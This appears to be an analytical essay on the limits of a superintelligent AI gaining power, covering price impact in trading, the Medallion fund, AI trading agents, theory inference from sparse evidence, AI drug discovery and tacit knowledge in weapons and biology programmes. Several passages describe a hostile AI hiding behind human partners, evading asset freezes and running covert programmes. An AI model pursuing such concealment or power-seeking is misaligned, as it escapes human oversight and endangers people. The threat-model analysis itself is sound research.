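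In their model, an asset's return has one part, *θ*, that anyone can learn by paying a cost *c*, and another part that nobody can learn. Informed traders buy when *θ* is high, which raises the price. Other traders try to infer *θ* from the price, but random changes in the asset's supply blur the signal. People keep buying information until it leaves them no better off, after its cost, than those who go without. At that point

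1 − *ρ*² = (e^(2*ac*) − 1) / *n*,

where *ρ* is the correlation between the price and *θ*, *a* is the traders' aversion to risk, and *n* is the variance of the learnable part divided by that of the unlearnable part. The left side is the share of the variation in *θ* that prices fail to reveal. If *n* = 1 and *ac* = 0.05, that share is 10.5%. Halving the cost of information reduces it to 5.1%.

AI that makes research cheaper for everyone should therefore make prices more accurate and reduce what any one trader can gain. The model does not cover a trader whose forecasts nobody else can buy.

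### How a trade uses up its own profit

Even a trader with exclusive knowledge can earn only so much from it, because buying pushes the price up. Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues (2019), in *Impact is not just volatility*, give the standard rule. An order of size *Q* moves the price by about

*Yσ*√(*Q*/*V*),

where *σ* is the share's daily volatility, *V* is the total volume traded in a day and *Y* is a constant close to one. If the volatility is 2% and the order equals a quarter of the day's volume, the price moves by 2% × √0.25 = 1%. If the share was 1% too cheap, the order has used up the whole mispricing.

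Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested the rule on eight years of records covering every account and every heavily traded stock on the Tokyo Stock Exchange. The exponent was one-half within statistical error, both for stocks and for individual traders. The constant averaged 0.84 across stocks, which would make the price movement in the example 0.84%. Bucci and colleagues find that trading more slowly barely reduces the movement. *Co-impact* (2018) finds that the rule works best for orders between a thousandth and a tenth of a day's volume, so the 1% is only a rough figure.

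The rule also determines how much a trader should buy. Because the price rises gradually during the purchase, the trader pays on average two-thirds of the final movement. If the share is too cheap by a fraction *e*, and *Y* = 1, the profit is

*Q* × (*e* − ⅔*σ*√(*Q*/*V*)),

ignoring the cost of selling later. This is highest when the order has pushed the price all the way to its correct value, and the trader then keeps a third of the original edge. For a share with 2% volatility and $100 million of daily trading, the best orders are:

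| Edge | Best order | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $250,000 | $83 |
| 0.2% | $1 million | $667 |
| 0.4% | $4 million | $5,333 |

In this setting, doubling the edge multiplies the profit by eight, because the trader gains more on each dollar and can also place a larger order. More capital soon stops helping, because it adds no profit once the trader can afford the most profitable order.

Rivals who spot the same mispricing reduce everyone's profit. *Co-impact* finds that the price responds to their combined order. If one fund buying a sixteenth of the day's volume would move the price by 0.5%, four funds each buying that much would move it by 1%.

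### The Medallion fund

Medallion, a fund run by Renaissance Technologies, probably has the best trading record in history. Jim Simons, a mathematician and former codebreaker, founded the firm. From 1988 to 2018, the fund returned an average of 66.1% a year before fees and 39.1% after. Whyte (2020) reports in *Famed Medallion Fund "Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit," Professor Claims* that the finance professor Bradford Cornell called it "the ultimate counterexample" to market efficiency.

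Medallion's forecasts were barely better than a coin toss, but the fund used them on millions of trades. Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive, reportedly told a friend that the fund was right on 50.75% of its trades. If the trades were equal, independent, even bets, the fund would be ahead 52% of the time after 100 trades and 93% of the time after 10,000. Cornell calculated that $100 compounding at Medallion's yearly returns before fees would have become about $400 million. Perfect monthly forecasts would have earned far less. An investor who knew every month whether shares would beat Treasury bills, and always held the better of the two, would have turned $100 into $331,288.

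But nobody could have earned that $400 million, because Medallion could not keep reinvesting its profits. *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?* (Guo and Liu, 2024) notes that the fund began with $20 million. Compounding at its reported returns would have turned this into $78 trillion by the end of 2018, more than the value of the entire US stock market. Its actual trading profits over those 31 years were a little over $100 billion. The firm closed the fund to outside money in 1993 and later paid out profits to hold the fund's size at about $5 billion, then $10 billion. Guo and Liu calculate that the true compound growth was 31.8% a year before fees, assuming the payouts earned nothing afterwards.

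Guo and Liu's figures partly show how quickly Medallion's returns would have fallen without the cap. From 2002 to 2009, the fund made an average of $4.2 billion a year with about $5.2 billion in capital. From 2010 to 2018, it made an average of $7.1 billion a year with nearly twice as much. The average return fell only from 81% to 72%, but market conditions also changed, and these figures can't show what would have happened at $50 billion.

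The firm's other decisions suggest that it saw little room to grow. In 2007 it managed $35.4 billion, according to Bloomberg, most of it in funds that used different methods and were meant for outside investors. Those funds have done much worse than Medallion. In 2018 two of them gained 8.5% and 3.2% while Medallion gained 76%. In early 2020, as markets fell, Institutional Investor (2020) reported that Medallion was up 24% and the outside funds were down 7–9%. The outside funds have sometimes done well, however. Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses* reports that two of them were up 12.3% and 22.4% for 2026 to the end of October.

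Medallion trades rapidly in many kinds of asset with a lot of borrowed money, whereas the main outside fund holds shares for long periods. The firm's skill earned enormous returns on small, brief mispricings but fairly ordinary ones on slower trades that could absorb more money. Price impact explains why the fast trades can absorb only a limited amount. The outside funds' record suggests that the firm's forecasts were also less valuable over longer periods, though the difference in borrowing makes the size of the gap in returns hard to interpret.

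### AI traders in 2025 and 2026

Early tests of language models as traders looked promising. In *StockBench* (2025), most models beat the 0.4% return from holding the shares over the same four months. *When Agents Trade* (2025), a live contest, also found that AI agents often beat buying and holding. But one agent's result on Tesla shares ranged from a 39% loss to a 22% gain depending on the language model it used. In the 50-day live test of *LiveTradeBench* (2025), success in one market did not carry over to others.

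Such short tests cannot separate skill from luck. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran six small and mid-sized models 91 times through a rising market, a slow decline and a crash. Runs of the same model that differed only in random seed finished 5.2 percentage points apart on average. No run showed a statistically significant *alpha*, the part of a return that exposure to the market and to common investment styles does not explain. Those exposures accounted for 78% of the median run's return, and the agents earned as much in trials where they saw no news.

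Wang also shows how easily a test can make a losing strategy look profitable. A simple rule for trading on earnings headlines made 0.32% per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by date, which let the rule act on news published after the market had closed. When the test released each headline only at its actual time of publication, the same rule lost 0.07% per trade.

AI agents trading live have done worse. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis et al., 2026) studied 3,505 accounts in which copies of one model traded their users' cryptocurrency for three weeks. Only 16% made a profit, partly because each trade cost 2.3% in fees. A later group of agents, trading mostly with simulated money at live prices, made money on 41% of its completed trades, versus 50% for a sample of human traders on the same exchange. Barton and colleagues also gave several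 leading models 416 recorded trading situations and found no significant difference between the models in the quality of their decisions. Users' settings largely determined how much risk these agents took, so stronger models may still help over longer periods or with better tools.

Accounts in the first group also tended to trade alike. On one day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same token within an hour. If a million copies of a good trader all reach the same conclusion and push the price against one another, they are therefore worth much less than a million independent traders.

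Professional investors have had respectable results with machine learning. A Bridgewater fund that relies mainly on it had raised more than $5 billion and gained 11% in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). But hedge funds as a whole gained about 12.6% that year, as Bloomberg's *Hedge Funds Turn Chaos Into Cash for Best Gains in 16 Years* (2026) reports.

The most striking claims are anecdotes. In Astral Codex Ten's July 2026 post on AI superforecasters, Scott Alexander relays one founder's account of an AI that turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another founder told him of beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rose or fell. Alexander believes them, but both founders sell AI forecasts, and he gives no trading records. Fair bets would have at most a one in 57,000 chance of turning $35 into $2 million,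 so if the Kalshi story is true, luck is an unlikely explanation unless tens of thousands of others tried.

Doing it again would have produced more than $100 billion, but the founder said the AI could not. It had already taken the easy money, he said, and people with similar AIs had started to compete for the rest.

A larger body of evidence comes from ForecastBench, the forecasting test on which the best AI systems had roughly matched superforecasters. Dominus compared 527 entries with the market prices for the same questions in August 2026. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was reliably more accurate after a correction for the number of entries tested. Cassi's AI system and the superforecasters' median came closest. The comparison slightly disadvantaged the forecasters, because the prices they saw were ten days older than the ones used in scoring.

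These results are compatible with the founders' stories because ForecastBench entrants have to answer every question, while a trader can look through thousands of prices and bet only on the few that look wrong. Alexander suggests that AI has an advantage because it can search hundreds of small markets a week. A person might need hours to find one mispricing and could then invest only a few thousand dollars before the price corrected.

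### What a far better forecaster could earn

Market prices are efficient only relative to the people and machines now trading. They reflect what those traders can profitably discover, so failed attempts to beat the market show little about what a much better forecaster could do. The Medallion fund made profits for 31 years in markets that many professors considered efficient.

A superintelligence could also look for mispricings in many more assets. Spending $25 million on the share in the earlier example would move its price by 1%, but spreading the money over 25 such shares would move each by only 0.2%. A trader who understood every share, bond, currency and commodity could therefore invest far more than Medallion before price impact consumed its profits. Hedge funds manage about $5 trillion and gained roughly $600 billion in 2025, nearly 90 times Medallion's average yearly profit in the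 2010s. An AI that tried to earn that much would find profitable trades harder to make, because traders who keep losing to a better-informed opponent trade less or demand better prices.

Building a company can produce more wealth than trading. When the quantitative trader Jim Simons died in 2024, he was the world's 49th-richest person, with an estimated $31.8 billion, according to Fortune (2024). Most of the people above him had founded or inherited companies. A company can grow by making things that customers want, so price impact does not cap its profits as it does a trader's. But it needs staff, suppliers, equipment and time, which a trader can mostly do without.

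### How far money becomes power

Price impact hardly affects a trader who is starting out. An order for $10,000 of the share in the example moves its price by only 0.02%. The limits on trading would do little to stop an AI with a real edge from earning its first few million dollars, which could pay for computing power, contractors and further attempts to make money. This supports the claim that intelligence can make up for starting with little money, at least at first.

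Turning wealth into decisive power is much harder than turning forecasts into wealth. All the profit the Medallion fund made in 31 years would pay for less than six days of US federal spending. Money also buys less in a contest when the other side has money too. Simons was a major donor to the Democrats and Mercer to the Republicans, so they spent some of the money they had earned together opposing each other.

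Wealth also depends on other people's cooperation. A bank balance is a claim that courts, banks and governments agree to honour, and they can freeze it if they learn that its owner is a hostile AI. Cryptocurrency is harder to seize, but somebody still has to accept it in exchange for chips, electricity or labour. An AI could hide behind human partners or a legitimate company, and the longer it stayed hidden, the more it could buy before anyone had a reason to refuse.

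## From falling apples to new drugs: can reasoning replace observation?

A trader can profit from information that already exists, but new technology often depends on facts that nobody has yet observed. If a superintelligence could work out those facts by reasoning, it could skip much of the experimental work that slows human scientists down. Yudkowsky argued for a bold version of this idea in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008).

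In Yudkowsky's story, a humanity much more intelligent than today's receives a message from aliens, one bit per second, through flickering stars. The message is a series of pictures, sent ten years apart. People study each one for years, and after the third they have a theory that predicts the later ones almost exactly. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He says a superintelligence watching a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple, although it might still rank Newton's theory higher.

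### What a bit of evidence can do

Yudkowsky accepts that one bit of data can, on average, eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Picking one theory out of a thousand equally likely ones therefore takes about ten bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and picking one out of a million takes about 20. A small colour picture from a webcam, 640 by 480 pixels with 24 bits per pixel, contains about 7.4 million bits before compression.

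The theories need not start out equally likely. Yudkowsky appeals to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of learning that considers every theory a computer could run. A theory whose shortest program is *L* bits long gets a starting weight of about 2^(−*L*), so each extra bit halves the weight. The basic equations of physics are short, so the true ones get a reasonable starting weight. No real computer can carry out this method in full, but Yudkowsky argues that the limit it sets is far above anything people have achieved. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* likewise argues that real limits on prediction do not imply that humans are close to them.

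Counting bits leaves out what the bits are about. When new data arrive, the odds between theories A and B change by the rule

new odds = old odds × (probability of the data if A is true / probability of the data if B is true).

If both theories predict the same picture, the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change, even if the picture contains millions of bits.

### Many theories fit three frames

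titotal, who is a computational physicist as well as the author of the chess experiment, used this point against Yudkowsky in a 2023 essay. titotal grants that a superintelligence might learn from a few frames that the world contains three-dimensional objects and that the apple falls with constant acceleration. But further frames soon add little, and many theories explain a constant acceleration. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a fixed force.

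Newton's theory, in which all masses attract one another, looks unlikely from this evidence. Two apples falling side by side do not visibly move toward each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, their attraction would move each of them about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, while a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder than they pull on each other. To explain the fall, the theory also requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple.

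General relativity is even harder to identify, because its corrections to Newton at the Earth's surface are about one part in a billion. An apple falls about 2 cm over three frames of ordinary video, so the two theories' predictions differ by less than the width of an atom. titotal's essay also shows readers a picture of an apple and one of grass, then reveals that both were made with computer graphics software that used neither theory.

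Some readers replied that general relativity might seem natural to a mind familiar with curved geometry, since its equations are short. Others noted that besides motion, a picture contains information about light in its shadows, colours and water droplets, and that relativity grew out of the study of light. titotal answered that a webcam records only three colour channels, which are not enough to reconstruct a full spectrum.

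The two sides were partly arguing about different claims. titotal took Yudkowsky to mean that the superintelligence would consider general relativity fairly likely, whereas the replies support only the claim that the theory would be on a long list of candidates. *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, a later repost, summarises the claim even more modestly, as deducing something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from a frame or two. That is plausible, but an engineer can't do much with a list of candidate theories until an observation shows which one is right.

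Even the humans in Yudkowsky's story rely on experiments. They read the aliens' physics papers and learn more from them than the aliens had, and later they send instructions to alien laboratories. A real AI system would also start with humanity's papers, so it would not need to derive known physics from an apple. The dispute matters for facts that are not in any paper.

### What Einstein had to go on

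Einstein completed general relativity in November 1915 with little evidence. Physicists knew that all objects fall at the same rate, which Loránd Eötvös had confirmed to about one part in 20 million by 1890. They also had a theory of light, and experiments showing that the measured speed of light does not depend on the Earth's motion. Einstein saw that if everything falls at the same rate, a person in a falling lift feels no gravity, and this led him to treat gravity as a feature of space and time. Physicists had known since Galileo that objects fall alike, which supports Yudkowsky's view that people overlook much of what their evidence implies.

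Mercury's orbit was a more precise clue. Its long axis slowly turns, slightly faster than the pull of the other planets can explain. Urbain Le Verrier put the unexplained part at 38 arcseconds (1/3,600ths of a degree) per century in 1859, and Simon Newcomb revised it to 43 in 1882. Some astronomers suspected an undiscovered planet, but searches found none. Another proposal was that gravity weakens with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. This would have produced the right amount of turning, but precise studies of the Moon's orbit ruled it out.

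A 1913 version of Einstein's theory gave only 18 arcseconds per century for the extra turning of Mercury's orbit. The final version gave 43 without any adjustable number. A serious rival theory, by the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström, also made all objects fall alike and agreed with Einstein's earlier work on light and motion. Nordström's theory was simpler, with one gravitational quantity at each point in space instead of Einstein's ten. But it had Mercury's orbit turning in the wrong direction and predicted that gravity does not bend light. A strong preference for simple theories would have favoured the wrong one until somebody compared it with astronomical observations.

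In 1919 two British expeditions photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse. General relativity predicted that starlight grazing the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice the amount calculated from Newton's theory. The expeditions' main results were about 1.6 and 2.0 arcseconds. In 2003 radio signals from the Cassini spacecraft matched Einstein's prediction to within a few parts in 100,000. Physicists needed such precision to test general relativity against theories devised since 1919, which contained a number they could adjust to bring the predictions as close to Einstein's as they liked.

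Most of Einstein's clues, and the geometry he needed, were in print by 1890. A superintelligence reading the journals that year might have proposed general relativity 25 years early. It could hardly have been confident of the theory in Galileo's time, before astronomers had the centuries of observations that showed Mercury's orbit shifting 43 arcseconds more per century than Newton's theory predicts.

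### AlphaFold and its 170,000 worked examples

Biologists also wanted to replace observation with calculation. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Physicists have known the equations that govern its atoms since the 1920s, but solving them exactly is hopeless. Just storing the quantum state of 28 electrons, with ten grid points in each dimension, would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

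DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 got round this by learning from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971. Laboratories had worked out these structures experimentally, at a typical cost of perhaps $100,000 each, or $17 billion in all. AlphaFold also uses databases of protein sequences from many species. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so the sequences contain clues to the shape. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold's typical error was about the width of an atom. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

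These predictions have made some laboratory work unnecessary. X-ray crystallography, the most common way of finding a protein's structure, records only part of the information needed to reconstruct it, and researchers often ran extra experiments to recover the rest. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues replaced those experiments with AlphaFold's predictions, which they combined with the X-ray data for 215 recently solved structures. This produced a largely correct model in 87% of cases.

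The following year, Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions directly with experimental data. Many matched closely, but even some of the most confident predictions had parts in the wrong place. The researchers recommended treating the predictions as very useful hypotheses. Knowing a protein's structure also isn't enough to tell whether the protein causes a disease, or whether blocking it would do a patient more good than harm.

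AlphaFold's success depended on having many correct answers to learn from. Sotala cites similar evidence from research on human experts. Weather forecasters and chess masters become very skilled because they soon find out whether they were right, while experienced clinical psychologists and stockbrokers do little better than novices. An AI system that predicts whether drugs work has far fewer examples to learn from than AlphaFold had, and each new one takes years to obtain.

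### AI-designed drugs meet the clinic

A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials. A review of trials from 2011 to 2020 by BIO, an American industry group, gives the usual lengths and success rates:

| Stage | Main question | Average length | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Is it safe enough to go on? | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work? | 3.6 years | 29% |
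| Phase 3 | Does it work in a large comparison? | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Official review | Should doctors be able to prescribe it? | 1.3 years | 91% |

Multiplying the success rates shows that about 8% of drugs that enter phase 1 reach the market, after an average of 10.5 years.

Jayatunga and colleagues reported in 2024 that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had succeeded in phase 1, but only 4 of 10 in phase 2. The phase 1 result suggests that AI is good at designing molecules that the body tolerates. The phase 2 sample is too small to show a difference from the usual success rate, since its 95% interval runs from 12% to 74%. If both rates held and success rates in later stages stayed the same, 18% of AI-discovered drugs that entered trials would reach the market. That would more than double the usual share, without making any single trial shorter.

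Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, has taken longer to test in people than it took to design. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule, and had a candidate in about 18 months. Human trials began in earnest in early 2022, and the first phase 2 results came in November 2024. In that trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 ml over 12 weeks at the highest dose and fell by 20 ml on placebo. The result is promising but uncertain, because these two groups had only 18 and 17 patients.

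Other drugs have failed at the same stage. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment proved safe in 2023 but did not relieve symptoms. In 2025, Recursion dropped a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain after early improvements on scans did not last.

The most advanced success is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that Nimbus Therapeutics designed with the software company Schrödinger, largely using physics-based simulation. Its current owner, Takeda, announced in December 2025 that the drug had succeeded in phase 3 trials. But in 2022, before those trials began, regulators approved another drug that targets the same protein, so there was already good evidence that the approach could work. Computation helped find a new molecule that treats the disease in a known way.

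Hall reported in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (September 2026) that drug discovery had not sped up nearly as much as mathematics.

### More ideas than laboratories can test

A survey the same month suggests this pattern extends well beyond medicine. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) asked 637 American and British scientists how AI had changed their work. On average, they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. According to Hall, 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

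A longer backlog does not mean slower science. Suppose a laboratory can test 20 ideas a year and one idea in 20 is right. With ten times as many ideas of the same quality, it would still make one discovery a year. If AI helped it choose which ideas to test, so that one in ten was right, it would make two. Codreanu told Gamble (2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*) that the survey did not measure the quality of the hypotheses waiting to be tested. About half the scientists said AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, which may raise the success rate while lowering the value of each success.

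Checking AI's output also takes time. Among the scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it on checking. Codreanu points out that researchers in computational fields can test an idea on a computer, whereas those in physical fields have to run an experiment to check a prediction.

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions and modelled how much faster research could become. As Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports, current AI could roughly double output in computational fields, and further automation could raise it up to 16-fold, but laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry. Researchers are more hopeful about their own fields. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that 98% of those surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery, though the respondents had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers.

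### Which delays can intelligence remove?

Better reasoning can reduce the number of experiments scientists need. A yes-or-no experiment provides at most one bit of information, and only if both results are equally likely beforehand. If a scientist is already 99% sure of the result, it provides 0.08 bits on average. Someone who always chose experiments with two equally likely results would learn about 12 times as much from each. But finding the right one of a thousand equally likely explanations would still take about ten such experiments, however intelligent the scientist. Instruments that return more data, such as DNA sequencers, can provide more than one bit per experiment.

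Researchers can also learn more from old experiments. Google DeepMind (2024) describes using its Gemini model to find the relevant papers in a collection of 200,000 and extract specific data from them within a day. When someone has already made the necessary observation, this removes the wait for a new one.

Simulation removes the need for observation when the rules are known and the calculation is feasible, as with the design of the drug zasocitinib. But computing time can rise steeply with the size of the system. If a method's running time grows as the fourth power of the number of electrons, a system with ten times as many electrons takes 10,000 times as long. Simulating a patient is also difficult because nobody has measured most of what goes on in a real one. For now, simulation mainly helps researchers decide which drugs to test.

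Running experiments in parallel saves time when they don't depend on one another, though it can't shorten any single experiment. With enough equipment, a thousand one-week tests can finish in a week. A chain of ten one-week tests, each chosen based on the result of the last, normally takes ten weeks. If every test has two possible results and the follow-ups can be planned in advance, a well-equipped laboratory could finish in a week by running every branch at once, but it would need to run 1,023 tests instead of ten.

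Money, organisation and political will removed years of delay from the development of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. Moderna and US government scientists settled on its design in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, so more intelligence could hardly have shortened that stage. Testing and authorisation took another 11 months, far less than usual, because governments paid for factories before the results were in and the company overlapped stages that normally follow one another. The final trial enrolled 30,000 volunteers, and researchers then had to wait for enough of them to catch the virus.

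Automated laboratories can work day and night, but the Stanford scientist James Zou told Hall that they are expensive and mostly limited to certain chemistry experiments. Work with animals is much harder to automate, and robots still have to wait for cells to grow. Faster production can also make interpretation the bottleneck. In 2023 researchers reported that a robotic laboratory in Berkeley had made 41 new materials in 17 days, but outside chemists who re-examined the data argued that none of them was new.

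More effective drugs would need smaller trials. Suppose 30% of patients recover on the existing treatment. A trial needs about 350 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 40%, by the usual statistical standard. If a better designer produced a drug on which 50% recovered, about 90 in each group would be enough. Doctors could recruit that many patients sooner, but if the disease takes two years to progress, they might still have to follow them for two years.

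The best hope of shortening that last wait is to find an early sign, such as a change in the blood, that reliably predicts the later outcome. A superintelligence might well find signs that people have missed, but it would need long-term records to confirm them. The early scans in Recursion's trial show how such signs can mislead.

An AI seeking power could ignore rules that protect patients, but it would still need time to find out whether an untested technology worked. Experiments also need equipment, materials and often people, any of which could expose the AI. Using technology that others have already tested would avoid much of this delay and risk.

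## Laboratory and factory know-how that is not written down

Copying a technology that others have already tested can still be slow, because written instructions rarely contain everything its makers know. *Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people use but have not written down and often cannot state. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, traces the idea to the chemist Michael Polanyi, who remarked that "we can know more than we can tell". Riding a bicycle is the usual example, since most riders cannot say how they stay upright and nobody teaches a child to ride with a list of instructions.

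An AI that had read everything ever published would still lack the know-how that people in laboratories and factories have never written down. It might work this out by reasoning, learn it from people who have it, or acquire it through practice, which is by far the slowest of the three.

### Lasers that nobody could build from the literature

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. Someone who had built one before could make the simplest version in a few days. For *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He reports that nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried. Every laboratory that succeeded had learned from another that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff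 who moved between them. Even after a visit, the next attempt often failed.

Collins gave Physics Today an example of what a visit revealed. The laser's circuit diagram was correct, but it did not show how long the wire between the capacitor and the top electrode should be. Someone working from the diagram would naturally put the large, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire would then be too long, and its inductance, which resists rapid changes in current, would stop the laser from working. People who had seen a working laser knew to build a frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

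A much more intelligent builder might not have needed that visit. Textbooks explain that longer wires have more inductance, so such a builder could have suspected the wire after the first failure, or before it.

Other gaps were harder to fill by reasoning, because the experts did not fully understand their own lasers. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining, which a second laboratory found impossibly difficult. A third had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, a fourth had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. An AI that relied on what the experts had said would have wrongly concluded that precise machining was necessary.

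Some of the missing knowledge was secret. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contains enough to show that the work was done, but never enough to let anyone else do it. The study therefore shows that the published accounts were inadequate, but not that an adequate one would have been impossible to write.

A later case involved less secrecy but took much longer. For about 20 years, physicists in Moscow had reported that sapphire crystals keep vibrating for a remarkably long time. Their best figure for sapphire's "quality factor", which measures how slowly the vibration dies away, was about eight times the highest obtained elsewhere. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes how a group in Glasgow finally came close to the Moscow figure. Its members spent a week in Moscow in 1998, and a Moscow physicist then spent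 a week in Glasgow, but they did not succeed until he returned for another week in 1999. A member of the Glasgow group soon repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

The Glasgow physicists said they had mainly learned patience from their visitor. They used to accept a figure if several runs in a morning agreed, but he would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed one. He also used a poorer vacuum for trial runs, which halved the two and a half hours of pumping before each measurement, allowing more attempts. Each lesson could have been written in a sentence, but nobody had realised that it needed writing down.

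### Weapons programmes that had the plans

Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, argue that building nuclear weapons also depends on know-how that is not written down. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb that the United States was about to test. Soviet designers set out to copy it with some of Europe's best physicists and Stalin's full support, but they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

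Missing tacit knowledge was not the only cause of these delays. The Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. Dennis describes a case without that complication, the second US weapons laboratory, which opened at Livermore in 1952. Its designers had access to all the written knowledge of the first laboratory, at Los Alamos, and their first two tests still failed. But they were also trying new designs, which might have failed even with more experienced designers.

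Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a weapons programme but will make it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on. Mackenzie and Spinardi likewise accept that people willing to take short cuts might produce a crude device reasonably quickly.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that the results of biological weapons programmes have rarely matched the investment. She compared the American and Soviet programmes with smaller ones run by Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She puts much of the blame on organisation, according to *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016). Repeated restructuring and poor coordination hampered the American programme, which in nearly three decades did not produce a weapon that suited the armed forces. In the Soviet Union, rigid planning and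 political interference encouraged staff to follow approved procedures and sometimes to fake results. Both countries suffered long delays and repeated failures when they moved work from one site to another.

Secrecy made all of this harder. Covert programmes chose people for loyalty rather than skill and organised the work to avoid detection, even where that made it less efficient.

The programmes failed relative to what they spent. Eden points out that the Soviet Union produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria despite its inefficiency. An organisation with enough money and time can get a dangerous result even if it is poorly managed.

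An AI could avoid some of these problems. Copies of one system that shared a goal would not need to be chosen for loyalty, and they could keep complete records and pass them on at once. But a hostile AI would have to work in secret, at least at first, and while it did, it would face many of the same difficulties as a covert human programme.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI removes the barrier. She argues that new tools, including AI, create problems that only new kinds of expertise can solve (summarised in George Mason University, 2024). That is often true when a tool is new, but it can stop being true. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that is now routine in biology and forensic science. At first, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a standard machine, so users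 now need only learn to operate it.

### A trial with 153 beginners

Language models let researchers test how much written advice can help someone without laboratory skills. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. If such questions cover most of what a laboratory worker needs to know, a beginner with access to the model should do well in laboratory work.

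The research group Active Site tested this in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their tasks represented stages in producing a virus, although the trial used a harmless one. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

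The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Before the results came in, biology experts and superforecasters had predicted that access to the models would more than double the completion rate:

| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| All three core tasks, actual | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
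| Growing cells, one of the three, actual | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The main result is very uncertain because there were only nine successes in total. The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success with models. The difference in growing cells fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

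Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all the tasks, using an analysis they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with access to the models also got further through the tasks. At 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people with access completed the stage than people without it. A very large benefit from the models of 2025 is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one is possible. The trial is still by far the best evidence available, because earlier laboratory studies, including one by Anthropic, were short or had ten or fewer participants.

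### Why high test scores did not carry over

One explanation is that experts write the test questions, in precise technical language that already identifies what has gone wrong and which details matter. A beginner may notice only that an experiment has failed, and is less able to recognise a bad answer. Heavy users of the models were no more likely to succeed at growing cells than light users.

Beginners also benefit from seeing a task done. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any other resource, including any single language model. Models can examine photographs of a participant's work, but 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded one.

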